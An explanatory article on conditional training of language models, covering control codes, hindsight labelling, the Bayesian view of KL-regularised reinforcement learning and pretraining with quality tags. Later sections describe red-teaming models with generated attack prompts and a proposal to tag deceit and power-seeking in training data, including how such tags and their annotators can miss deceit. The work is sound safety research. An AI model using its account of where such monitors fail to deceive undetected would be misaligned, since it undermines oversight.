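# Steering language models with statements that describe the output to come

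## What does it mean to condition a model on a description of its future output?

A language model is a program that continues text. One way to control what it writes is to train it on passages that each follow a description, such as a quality tag, a one-line summary, a score or a reader's comment. The model learns from many such pairs what sort of text follows what sort of description. A user can then describe a text that does not exist yet, and the model writes one to match. This method is usually called conditional training. The description is a control statement, and the annotator is whoever or whatever produces it, such as a person, a classifier or another language model.

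### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the identity behind this as

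p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

Text already in the context affects everything the model writes after it. Conditioning on a prefix means fixing the opening tokens and letting the model continue from there, as anyone who types a prompt does. But the model has to infer from the prompt what sort of document it is in. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a training set that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. After ordinary training, a few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can make the model write like Reddit, no matter who put them there. If every training passage is labeled with its source, the model can read the source instead of guessing it,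 and the user can set it.

CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model that Salesforce Research released in 2019, does this. Its designers put a control code c, such as "Wikipedia" or "Reviews", in front of the training text, so the model learned p(x | c), which is the product above with each token also conditioned on c. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the code "Horror", and a satisfied customer's account of a kitchen purchase under "Reviews". Invented web addresses also worked as codes. When an address described a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair if the year in the address was 2007, and about Trump and May if it was 2018. Blair had left office three months before the date in the 2007 address. Keskar and colleagues offer these samples as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often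 the codes work.

### Labelling in hindsight

CTRL's codes were already in the data, since every web page has an address. Most useful descriptions have to be written by someone, and the natural time to write them is after the text exists. This is called hindsight labelling.

Suppose a shop has kept three replies its staff sent to customers who complained about late parcels. An annotator reads each reply and writes one line about it.

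| Reply, written first | Description, written second |
| --- | --- |
| We're sorry your parcel is late. I have refunded the delivery charge, and it should reach you on Thursday. | Apologises, refunds the delivery charge, gives a new date. |
| Delivery times are estimates. Please see section 4 of our terms. | Curt; points to the terms and offers nothing. |
| Oh no, how frustrating! I've asked the depot to look into it and I'll write again tomorrow. | Warm; promises to follow up, offers no money. |

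The shop now reverses the order, so each training example consists of the customer's complaint, then the description, then the reply. Training is ordinary next-token prediction on these strings, with no reward and no second network. The model needs no special components to read the description, which is made of ordinary tokens. *PatentTransformer-2* (2020) fed the structural metadata of patents to the language model GPT-2 in the same way. Only one reply in three contains the word "refunded", so the word is unlikely given the complaint alone. It becomes likely when the description mentions a refund, so the model predicts better by using the description.

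Then a fourth customer writes in about a late kettle. The shop supplies a new description, "Warm; apologises, refunds the delivery charge, promises to write again tomorrow", and the model continues from there. None of the three earlier replies fits the whole description, but each part of it appears somewhere in the file. Real training needs far more than three examples, and usually a model that has already learned English from general text. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) also base their method on the hope that a model can combine parts it has seen separately. They compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training only on more ordinary captions.

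The curt reply stays in the training file on purpose. The model learns to write curtly after the word "curt", and the shop never has to include that word in its prompts. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to label bad text instead of deleting it, since the model still learns from the text but doesn't have to imitate it in use.

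Relabelling by outcome comes from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have been perfect if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can store it as a success at that other goal. In the paper's simplest test, a program had to turn one string of bits into another and received no signal until every bit matched. A standard algorithm handled strings of up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelled goals handled strings of 50 bits.

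Researchers now apply the same method to language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent that compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price cap has failed its task, but its comparison correctly answers a slightly different request. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) has a language model write that request and leaves the agent's run unchanged. Training on the relabelled failures as well as the successes raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) applies hindsight to the agent's surroundings in four domains, including customer service. There the annotator writes down the context and rules that "would have been sufficient to predict" what the agent saw next.

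Ding also measured errors by the annotator, the weak point of the procedure. At first, 5.9 per cent of the rewritten requests did not fit the run they described. The figure fell to 2.9 per cent after Ding discarded runs with serious reasoning errors and required two unrelated language models to approve each request. Training treats wrong labels the same as right ones, so the model learns from these errors too.

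### Four kinds of control statement

The one-line description is only one thing that the shop could put in front of a reply. For the first reply in the table, the options look like this:

| Kind | Example | Who or what supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality label | good | A classifier or a rule with a cut-off |
| Description of content | Apologises, refunds the delivery charge, gives a new date. | A person, a language model, or words taken from the text itself |
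| Target score | 5 out of 5 | The customer's rating, or points from a game |
| Verbal feedback | Thanks, that sorted it at once. | A reader, human or machine |

Quality labels are the crudest kind of description. Korbak and colleagues automatically marked every sentence or line of the training data as "good" or "bad". The labels came from a classifier for offensive comments, a detector of personal information and a program that checks the style of Python code. At run time, the user supplies only the "good" marker.

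Descriptions of content can be much richer. He, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *CTRLsum*, trained a summariser on keywords extracted by comparing each article with its finished summary. A basketball fan can then enter a player's name and get a summary about that player. They also dropped some keywords at random during training, because otherwise the model relied on them so heavily that it rarely used other words. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copy a piece of the later text itself, rather than a description of it, to an earlier point and place it between two markers. At run time, the user or the model can fill in the text between the markers. Castillo and colleagues label each short segment with features from a list of 844, some marked as present and some as absent.

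A target score is a number that the output should earn, and it matters most where a program acts in a game or a simulated world. Verbal feedback can also serve as a control statement, even though it normally comments on something finished. In the method of Luo and colleagues, the model writes a reply, a critic comments on it, and the model then trains on the comment followed by the reply. After training, the user supplies the comment they would like to be able to make about the output, such as that the code is correct, efficient and compact.

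Feedback of this sort takes effect at a different time from ordinary criticism in a conversation, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) sorts the uses of language by when they take effect: in setting the task, in revising an answer at run time, or in training. If a user tells a chatbot that its third step contains an error, the chatbot may revise that answer, but its weights don't change. Training the model on the same sentence followed by the faulty answer does change the weights, and teaches the model what an answer with an error in its third step looks like.

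Castillo and colleagues trace the generation of text from explicit attributes back to work by Ficler and Goldberg in 2017. CTRL then applied the approach to a large model, using 140 gigabytes of text and around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Also in 2019, Schmidhuber proposed in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* that a learning machine should take reward as an input, through commands such as "get so much reward within so much time", and should also create commands afterwards that match what it had already done. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this idea worked best when combined with transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and applied to fixed sets of past experience. The best-known example is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), in which the desired score acts as a prompt. Korbak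 and colleagues, who extended the use of labels to pretraining on general text in 2023, noted that their method resembles it.

### How this differs from other ways of directing a model

At run time, a control statement and an ordinary instruction can have identical wording. For example, "Apologise and refund the delivery charge" could be either. They differ in how their training pairs were made. In ordinary instruction data, the request is written first and somebody then tries to answer it. Some answers don't do what was requested, and unless someone removes them, the model learns to respond to similar requests with similar failures. A hindsight label is written from the text that follows it in the training pair, so it matches that text as closely as the annotator can manage. However, hindsight labels can only describe text that a person or model has already written.

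Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, had a model answer reasoning problems, checked the answers, and rewrote each instruction to match the answer given, even when it was wrong. Averaged over twelve tasks, training on these hindsight-relabelled examples beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 11.2 per cent and training on correct answers alone by 32.6 per cent. The feedback was only right or wrong, so the experiment supports relabelling but provides little evidence about richer descriptions.

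Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, instead shifts the model towards outputs with a high predicted score. The score comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of outputs. In the shop, curt replies would become rarer for every customer, whereas conditional training keeps all three styles available and leaves the choice to run time. Luo and colleagues add that a single score loses information, because "redundant but correct" and "compact but with many typos" might both score 0.8. The two methods do overlap, since Korbak and colleagues' annotator is itself a reward function and the same scorer could serve either. Conditional training uses the score as a label, while reinforcement learning trains the model to raise it.

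Activation steering leaves the training data unchanged and instead alters a trained model's activations, the numbers it computes on its way to a prediction. An engineer can average the activations over warm replies and over curt ones, take the difference, and add that vector while the model writes. The engineer can choose a new vector at any time without retraining the model. Control codes, by contrast, have to be chosen before training. When *Plug and Play Language Models*, an early method that steers through activations, was compared with CTRL on seven topics, CTRL had no code for two of them, military and space. Castillo and colleagues chose their long list of features with this problem in mind.

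Researchers disagree about how well activation steering works. Castillo and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which steering vectors did poorly against simple prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) has since reported that steering with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into separate features, can outperform simple baselines.

### Fit and intention

Suppose the shop asks for a reply that offers a refund, and the model writes one that offers a voucher. The output does not fit the statement. Compliance is how often, or how closely, the output does fit, and one can measure it by labelling the output and comparing that label with the request. For example, He and colleagues counted how many summaries mentioned the person the user had named. They had people judge factual correctness separately, since a summary can name the right player and get the match wrong.

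Output can also match its description perfectly and still be useless. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* describes how its author's brother wanted the chatbot Claude to write emails in his style. Claude summed up the samples he uploaded with phrases like "clear, concise, professional language", and the emails it then wrote sounded like Spock. They were presumably clear, concise and professional, so the fault lay in the description, which fit the brother's emails but also many other people's. The essay proposes that a good description of a style should make the original samples more probable when it is placed before them in the model's context.

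Measuring compliance does not catch this second failure. If the shop's annotator labeled a reply warm whenever it contained an exclamation mark, the model will learn to add exclamation marks, and the same annotator will then score its replies as warm.

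## Why does labelling text with its own description give control?

Next-token training only pulls the model's predictions towards the frequencies in the shop's training file, with no separate reward for following a description. The model will therefore follow a description only as closely as the text in the file matches its descriptions. Given a few probabilities, one can calculate what a perfectly trained model would write under any control statement in its data, and this can fall well short of the request.

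### The formula

Let x be the prompt (here a customer's complaint), o an output and c a control statement. The calculation needs two probabilities:

- π(o | x), the reference distribution, is the probability of output o after prompt x when there is no control statement.
- p(c | x, o) is the probability that the annotator, having read x and o, writes c about them.

Since the annotator labels each output after it exists, the pair (o, c) makes up a share π(o | x) · p(c | x, o) of the examples with prompt x. Among the examples that carry c, output o has the share

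P(o | x, c) = π(o | x) · p(c | x, o) / P(c | x)

where P(c | x) is the numerator added up over all possible outputs, or simply how often the annotator writes c about replies to x. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is called the posterior distribution. The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these shares, so a perfectly trained model samples from the posterior. Luo and colleagues point out a practical advantage of this. Nobody can compute the probability that a human reader would write one particular comment, but training needs only the comments that readers actually wrote.

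The annotator judges finished replies, but the model writes one token at a time. Bayes' rule still applies at each step, where a candidate token's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by the factor by which choosing it raises or lowers the chance that the finished reply will earn c. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an essay on agents built from models like the decision transformer, derives a similar stepwise rule for rewards but doubts that a model could estimate the factor without a separate reward model. Conditional training avoids the separate estimate because the model learns the product of the reference probability and the factor directly from labelled text.

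### Three replies and two labels

Suppose that, with no label, the shop's model answers a complaint with one of three replies. Reply A is the curt one that cites the terms (probability 0.90), reply B is warm and promises to follow up (0.09), and reply C apologises and refunds the delivery charge (0.01). The annotator uses a vague label, "helpful", and applies it to A with probability 0.1, to B with 0.5 and to C with 0.9. A sharper label, "takes responsibility for the delay", has the same probabilities for B and C but only 0.01 for A. In a file of 1,000 replies, the expected counts are:

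| Reply | All replies | Labelled "helpful" | Share | Labelled "takes responsibility" | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, curt | 900 | 90 | 62% | 9 | 14% |
| B, warm | 90 | 45 | 31% | 45 | 71% |
| C, refund | 10 | 9 | 6% | 9 | 14% |
| Total | 1,000 | 144 | | 63 | |

A user who asks this model for a helpful reply gets the curt one about 62 per cent of the time. This accurately reflects the training data, where most of the replies that the annotator called helpful were curt because curt replies were so common to begin with. With the sharper label, the share of curt replies falls to 14 per cent, even though the annotator treats B and C the same way as before.

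Adding a label multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs by how many times more likely the annotator is to apply the label to the first than to the second. Reply A starts out 90 times as common as reply C. The annotator is nine times as likely to apply "helpful" to C as to A, so with that label A is still ten times as common. The annotator is 90 times as likely to apply "takes responsibility" to C, so with that label the two are equally common. Control therefore depends on how well the label discriminates between outputs, and the more common output stays more common unless the label discriminates strongly enough to cancel its initial advantage.

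Two outputs that the annotator labels the same way also keep their original proportion to each other. If a label always applied to B and C and never to A, a model given that label would write B 90 per cent of the time and C 10 per cent. To get refunds, the shop needs a statement that separates B from C, such as "refunds the delivery charge". This is a good reason to use detailed descriptions rather than just "good".

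The calculation also shows how often a perfect model would comply with a label. The annotator would call 27.5 per cent of the replies written under "helpful" helpful, up from 14.4 per cent with no label. For "takes responsibility", the figure would rise from 6.3 to 49 per cent. Replying with C every time would score 90 per cent on either label, but conditional training doesn't aim for that. A comment under *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* explains that such a model tries to behave like the past episodes that got the requested score, rather than maximise its chance of getting that score.

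Real labels can be just as lopsided. Luo and colleagues took a model trained on written feedback and tested it on competition mathematics. Its accuracy was 17.1 per cent with a fully negative comment and 68.5 per cent with a fully positive one. The model they started from scored 63.8 per cent with no comment, so asking for bad work changed accuracy far more than asking for good work.

### The same answer from reward maximisation

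The posterior is also the solution to a problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose we want a distribution q over outputs that earns the label as often as possible without straying too far from the reference. Give each output a reward equal to log p(c | x, o), the logarithm of the probability that the annotator would apply the label. Then subtract the KL divergence of q from the reference, which is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of log(q(o) / π(o | x)). It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The quantity to maximise is

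J(q) = average of log p(c | x, o) − KL(q ‖ π)

By the formula above, π(o | x) · p(c | x, o) equals P(o | x, c) · P(c | x). Putting this into J and collecting terms gives

J(q) = log P(c | x) − KL(q ‖ P(· | x, c))

The first term does not depend on q. The second is smallest, at zero, when q is the posterior, so the posterior is the unique best choice. Here are three candidates for the label "helpful", using natural logarithms:

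| Distribution over A, B, C | Average log-probability of the label | KL from the reference | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference (90%, 9%, 1%) | −2.14 | 0 | −2.14 |
| Always C | −0.11 | 4.61 | −4.71 |
| Posterior (62%, 31%, 6%) | −1.66 | 0.28 | −1.94 |

Without the KL term, "always C" would score highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it's a flaw in the objective itself. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, maximising it alone would put all the probability on the single best text. The KL penalty, which engineers had added to keep models fluent, turns the problem into Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The mathematics is older than language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof in a few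 lines and notes that it is the standard justification for variational inference, a common way of approximating Bayesian posteriors.

On this view, choosing the target distribution and reaching it are separate problems. For example, the shop could leave its model untrained and have the annotator read every draft, discarding drafts until one fits the label. That would produce the same 62, 31 and 6 per cent, but it would take about seven drafts for each "helpful" reply and 16 for each that "takes responsibility". If the label is too vague, the target is wrong, and more training or more drafts won't fix it.

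Reinforcement learning has a parameter that conditional training lacks, the coefficient β that multiplies the KL penalty in the usual objective. The solution to that objective is proportional to π(o | x) · exp(reward / β). If the reward is the log-probability of the label, β = 1 gives the posterior, while β = 0.5 squares the annotator's probabilities and gives roughly 23, 57 and 20 per cent. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to C.

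Engineers often set β very low. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, if two outputs start equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. So the two methods share a form, but reinforcement learning as people usually run it has a far more concentrated target than conditional training does.

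Even a low β doesn't make a rare output more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. In mathematics training, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that correct answers keep their original proportions relative to one another at any value of β. They correct this by raising the rewards of the rarer good answers until all good answers are equally likely. A developer using conditional training would have to achieve the same effect by changing the labels or the mix of examples.

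### Where the equivalence stops

The proof compares two finished distributions, and real training may reach neither. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the Bayesian reading holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training early, once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also concede that their account doesn't explain why other researchers saw average reward rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training on human feedback.

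The two methods also penalise different errors, so they can produce different models unless the model is flexible enough to match the target exactly. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and penalises outputs that are unlikely under the target. Conditional training samples from the data and penalises the model for giving those samples low probability. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. The reinforcement learning penalty puts the curve on one peak and misses the other, while the conditional training penalty stretches it over both, including the gap between them where the target has little probability. Language models are much more flexible than a bell curve, and it's unclear how much of this carries over to them.

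The most important limit for a user is that training determines the solution only for feedback that could have occurred in the data, as Luo and colleagues state. If the annotator never wrote c about any reply to x, then P(c | x) is zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and any behaviour would fit the training data equally well. A user can still supply such a statement at run time.

The shop's description for its fourth customer, whose kettle was late, was a request of this kind. The model may well handle it by combining parts it has seen separately, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will. No label can produce an output whose reference probability is zero, because the product is still zero however likely the annotator is to apply that label.

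### Why the model learns to use the label

So far the model has been perfect by assumption. A real model starts training with no tendency to use the label, and could in principle go on ignoring it. Castillo and colleagues use information theory to explain why it doesn't. In their notation C is the context (not the refund reply), Y is the text that follows, and F is the label, which in their models is a set of features. The entropy H(Y | C) measures how uncertain Y remains once C is known. It is also the lowest average loss that a model can reach if it sees only the context. A model that uses the label as well can get down to H(Y | C, F). The difference between the two floors is the conditional mutual information,

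I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

which is the amount that the label reveals about the coming text beyond what the context reveals already. A model that ignores the label cannot get below H(Y | C). Training keeps pushing the loss down, and past that point it can fall only if the predictions depend on the label. That dependence is what the user later exploits to steer.

The entropy over the three replies is 0.52 bits without a label. Knowing whether the annotator wrote "helpful" lowers it to 0.44, and knowing whether it wrote "takes responsibility" lowers it to 0.34. The more specific label gives more control, and learning to use it reduces the training loss by more than twice as much (0.17 bits against 0.08).

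A model can reach the lower floor only if it receives a true label. If it has to guess the label from the context, the guess adds no information beyond the context, and the floor returns to H(Y | C). Castillo and colleagues conclude that conditional training makes the predictions depend on the label but does not lower the loss at generation time.

An experiment with artificial languages fits this account. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, built 32 grammars from five two-way choices of rules and trained models on strings labelled with none, some or all of those choices. Models trained with labels had a much lower loss if they also received labels at test time, but without them they did no better than a model that had never seen any.

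Models trained with labels also got worse at working out the grammar from a short piece of text. Given the first five tokens of a string and no labels, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 per cent of the time. The model trained with all five labels never did, even though half of its training strings had the labels masked. Given 25 tokens, the two models did about equally well (82 and 83 per cent). A model that can usually get the answer from a label seems to get less practice at inferring it from a little text, which matters if the model will sometimes be used without labels.

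### When the label adds nothing

If the context already implies the label, then I(Y; F | C) is zero and training does not teach the model to use the label. A training file can therefore be full of accurate labels and still teach very little control. For example, suppose a passage begins with three paragraphs in the style of an encyclopedia, and the fourth is labelled "Wikipedia". The label is correct, but a model that ignores it predicts the fourth paragraph just as well. If a user later puts the label "Reddit" on a similar passage, the model will tend to follow the style of the earlier paragraphs instead of the label.

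The same thing happens within a single output. The total gap is a sum over tokens, and a label adds to it only where the earlier words leave some uncertainty about what follows. In the shop's three replies, the label adds to the gap only at the first word, because that word ("Delivery", "Oh" or "We're") identifies the reply.

One remedy is to make the context less informative. Castillo and colleagues splice their training documents, joining segments from different sources so that the earlier text is less useful for predicting what follows and the label is relatively more useful. In a comparison at 400 million parameters, splicing raised their measure of steerability by 12.2 per cent at full strength, with no change in fluency. But splicing appeared to make steering worse in ordinary models without a separate channel for labels, so the remedy may depend on the model's design.

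Finer labels also add information. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, put various labels in front of web pages during pretraining and tested the models with the labels left blank. A quality score rounded to 3, 4 or 5 made no noticeable difference. When the score was given to one more digit, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched the benchmark results of standard training on 100 billion.

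This result fits the information argument, but the number of possible labels can't fully explain it. A scheme with 576 combinations of topic and format didn't speed up learning either, although it could carry more information than a two-digit score. The experiment also measured how fast models learn, not how well the labels steer them. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which topic and format labels steered a model better than web addresses did, even though only the addresses sped up training.

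A label can also reveal too much. Web addresses used as labels make loss fall quickly. Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying, since an address often contains the page's title and the model can take upcoming words from it. In an extreme case, Castillo and colleagues gave an early version of their model labels computed from the correct answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It scored 92 per cent, while the finished model stays below 40. Those labels were highly informative, but a user would already need to know the answers to write them.

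## Do quality labels in the pretraining data control behaviour later?

A quality label avoids the problem with those exam labels, since a user can ask for good text without knowing what it will contain. Korbak and colleagues got strong control from just two tags, "good" and "bad", which they used throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They got this control even though "good" is about as vague as the shop's "helpful", with which the model still wrote curt replies 62 per cent of the time.

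### Tagging every sentence

The annotators were three existing programs, one for each kind of unwanted text. Detoxify estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, Scrubadub searches for personal information such as names, email addresses and card numbers, and pycodestyle finds violations of PEP8, the Python style guide. For personal information and code, the score was the number of problems found per character.

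Korbak and colleagues then tagged each sentence or line as good or bad by comparing its score with a cut-off. A sentence counted as good if its toxicity probability was no higher than about 0.00056. For personal information and code, the cut-off was zero, so a single email address or misplaced space made the whole sentence or line bad. CTRL had put its codes in front of much longer stretches of text, but Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better in front of every sentence or line. They left 1 per cent of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's handling of ordinary text.

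At run time, the software sets the probability of the bad tag to zero at every step after the opening good tag. In the tests on toxicity and personal information, it also blocked further good tags, so a single tag at the start had to control a sample of up to 128 tokens.

The experiment compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores to guide training. Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the rest to reach the planned number of training tokens. Unlikelihood training treats good sentences normally but lowers the probability of every token in a bad one. Reward-weighted regression keeps all the text and gives higher-scoring sentences more weight. Advantage-weighted regression bases each sentence's weight on how far its score exceeds a predicted score. Every model had 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and trained on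 3.32 billion tokens.

Over 4,096 samples, average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. As a rough guide to general ability, Korbak and colleagues also measured each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. Only conditional training was among the best trade-offs between unwanted output and KL divergence on all three tasks (toxicity, personal information and code). Filtering came closest to matching it and produced the cleanest code, but it reduced general ability the most on the personal information and code tasks. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the conditionally trained models averaged 71.4 (toxicity) and 72.5 (personal information), against 72.1 for ordinary training in both cases. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, however, conditional training did worse than ordinary training and no better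 than filtering or either regression method.

The formula in the previous section suggests why a word as vague as "good" worked. The shop's annotator called one curt reply in ten helpful, but this scorer had a fixed cut-off and never labelled a sentence above it good. A perfectly trained model given that label would therefore keep every sentence below 0.00056. The actual average was about twice that, though the comparison is rough because the scorer read whole samples instead of single sentences. Detoxify both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the figures measure how well the model complied with Detoxify's labels and would not reflect any toxicity that Detoxify fails to detect.

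Korbak and colleagues then attacked the models with prompts meant to draw out bad text. They used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, to write the prompts over ten rounds, building on those that had worked best. After the tenth round, the conditionally trained models' average scores for toxicity and personal information were still up to ten times lower than the ordinary models' scores. But the scores kept rising, with no sign of levelling off.

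The worst individual prompts are less reassuring than the averages. On toxicity, the most effective prompt listed scored 0.96 against the ordinary model and 0.16 against the tagged one. But the tagged model did worse on personal information. A row of five email addresses made it produce about one personal detail for every 17 characters, while the worst prompt listed for the ordinary model produced one for every 28. A row of addresses makes another address very likely, and one tag at the start evidently didn't outweigh that.

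### Does it matter when the tags arrive?

Developers usually pretrain a model on everything and correct its behaviour afterwards. To test this order, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of their training and gave them tagged text for the rest, keeping the total amount of training the same. On personal information, the model with tags from the start scored 0.0013, the one with tags for the second half scored 0.0018, and the one with tags for only the last tenth scored 0.0023. The model tagged from the start also took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

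Part of this gap may arise because the tags were new tokens for the fine-tuned models, rather than because bad habits are hard to unlearn. Performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the tags were introduced, which is a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results were not competitive. The comparison therefore shows that early tags beat late tags in small models, but it does not show how early tags compare with reinforcement learning as the large laboratories practise it.

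### A tag for deceit

Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposed extending the tags to the traits that most worry people in AI safety. He would put one tag where deceit, power-seeking, criminality or psychopathy starts in the training data and another where it ends. P(DOOM) is his estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, which fell after he read about the good and bad tags.

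At run time the software would set the probability of the opening tag to zero. Dearnaley sees a language model as imitating many human authors and characters, and settling on one as the text goes on. With the deceit tag blocked, he argues, the model should never start to imitate someone it recognises as a liar. Developers could also adjust a tag's probability instead of blocking it. A customer-service bot might never use the "angry" tag, while a tool for novelists could allow it where the plot clearly calls for it.

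The tag would also serve as a warning, because the software can read its probability at every token before setting it to zero. If the probability rises sharply, the model was close to writing something deceitful, perhaps because a user had entered a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the safeguards).

All of this depends on how well the annotator labels the text. Dearnaley points out that it would only have to detect lies by people who wrote before it existed and were not trying to fool it, not lies by a superintelligent AI. He thinks GPT-4 could learn to do this and a cheaper model could then learn to reproduce its labels.

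However, deceit is much harder to spot in a sentence than a swear word or an email address. The shop's line "I have refunded the delivery charge" is true in one email and a lie in another, and the annotator could tell which only from the shop's accounts. The annotator would need to know the facts, what the writer believed and what the writer wanted the reader to believe. It would also have to flag text that recommends deceit but pass text that warns against it. Labelling in hindsight helps where a later page exposes the lie, as in a detective novel or a court report, because the annotator can read to the end first, but most lies on the web have no later page that exposes them.

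Suppose 200 of every 10,000 sentences are deceitful, and the annotator catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 160 deceitful sentences and 98 honest ones, and misses 40 deceitful ones. If the model learned these labels perfectly, blocking the tag would cut deceit from 2 per cent of sentences to 0.4 per cent, but the remaining deceit would all be of the kind the annotator can't spot. A warning based on the tag would miss it too, because the model learned the tag from the same annotator, and 38 per cent of the warnings would be for honest sentences. Real models may generalise beyond their labels, as Dearnaley hopes, but nobody could check that with the same annotator.

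There is some evidence that a model can predict an annotator's verdict. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues placed two-digit scores for educational quality after documents instead of before them, and the model predicted the scores very accurately. But educational quality can largely be judged from the text alone, so the result may not extend to deceit, which often can't be.

Dearnaley acknowledges that every trait needs its own annotator, every change to the tags requires another pretraining run, and skilled attackers can usually fool a classifier. He doesn't expect the method to work for an AI that can invent new kinds of misconduct.

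### Tags for harmful text

The closest thing to a test of this proposal concerns harm rather than deceit. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that two annotators had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Even harm was hard to label. In early trials, one language model scored an article about motorised sunglasses 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", and another scored a page of Christmas worksheets 3 for "illegal activity". Neither model became a final annotator, but the final labels also erred on the strict side, because Maini and colleagues preferred false alarms to misses and so used the higher of the two annotators' scores for each text.

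In the pretraining data, a harmfulness tag appears at random points in the unsafe passages, at 5 per cent of the token positions, and never in safe ones. During generation, a method called SafeBeam uses the tag's predicted probability, much as in Dearnaley's warning, and the user doesn't supply the tag. At each step, SafeBeam considers several ways to continue the text and calculates how likely the tag is to come next after each. It discards the half with the highest tag probability and keeps the most likely of the rest. Because SafeBeam ranks the candidates and has no fixed cut-off, it discards half of them even when all are harmless, and it still chooses from the remaining half when all are harmful.

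The tags were one of several changes to the training data, which the paper adds one at a time. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. Before the fine-tuning, they almost never complied, but harmless fine-tuning of this sort tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
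| --- | --- |
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Removing the unsafe text made results worse, although filtering had worked well for Korbak and colleagues. They had mostly scored text that a model wrote without a prompt. A model that has never seen harmful material may write clean text unprompted and still respond badly to harmful requests.

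The best available estimate of the tags' own effect is the last step in the table, where the success rate falls by about 60 per cent. Some of that fall may be due to SafeBeam, since it's unclear how the models in the comparison generated their answers.

When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during fine-tuning, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, which they contrast with 8 per cent for tags in pretraining. But the model with late tags had apparently pretrained on raw text, without the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons, so its proper baseline is 38.8 per cent. Against that baseline, late tags removed less than a quarter of the successful attacks. Early tags still worked better, but by a smaller margin than the figures of 8 and 30 suggest.

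### Labels that need no judge

Tagging documents for quality or harm requires running an annotator over the whole training set. Web documents already come with an address, which often indicates something about their quality. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used this information in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts each document's site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90 per cent of training and omits it for the last 10 per cent.

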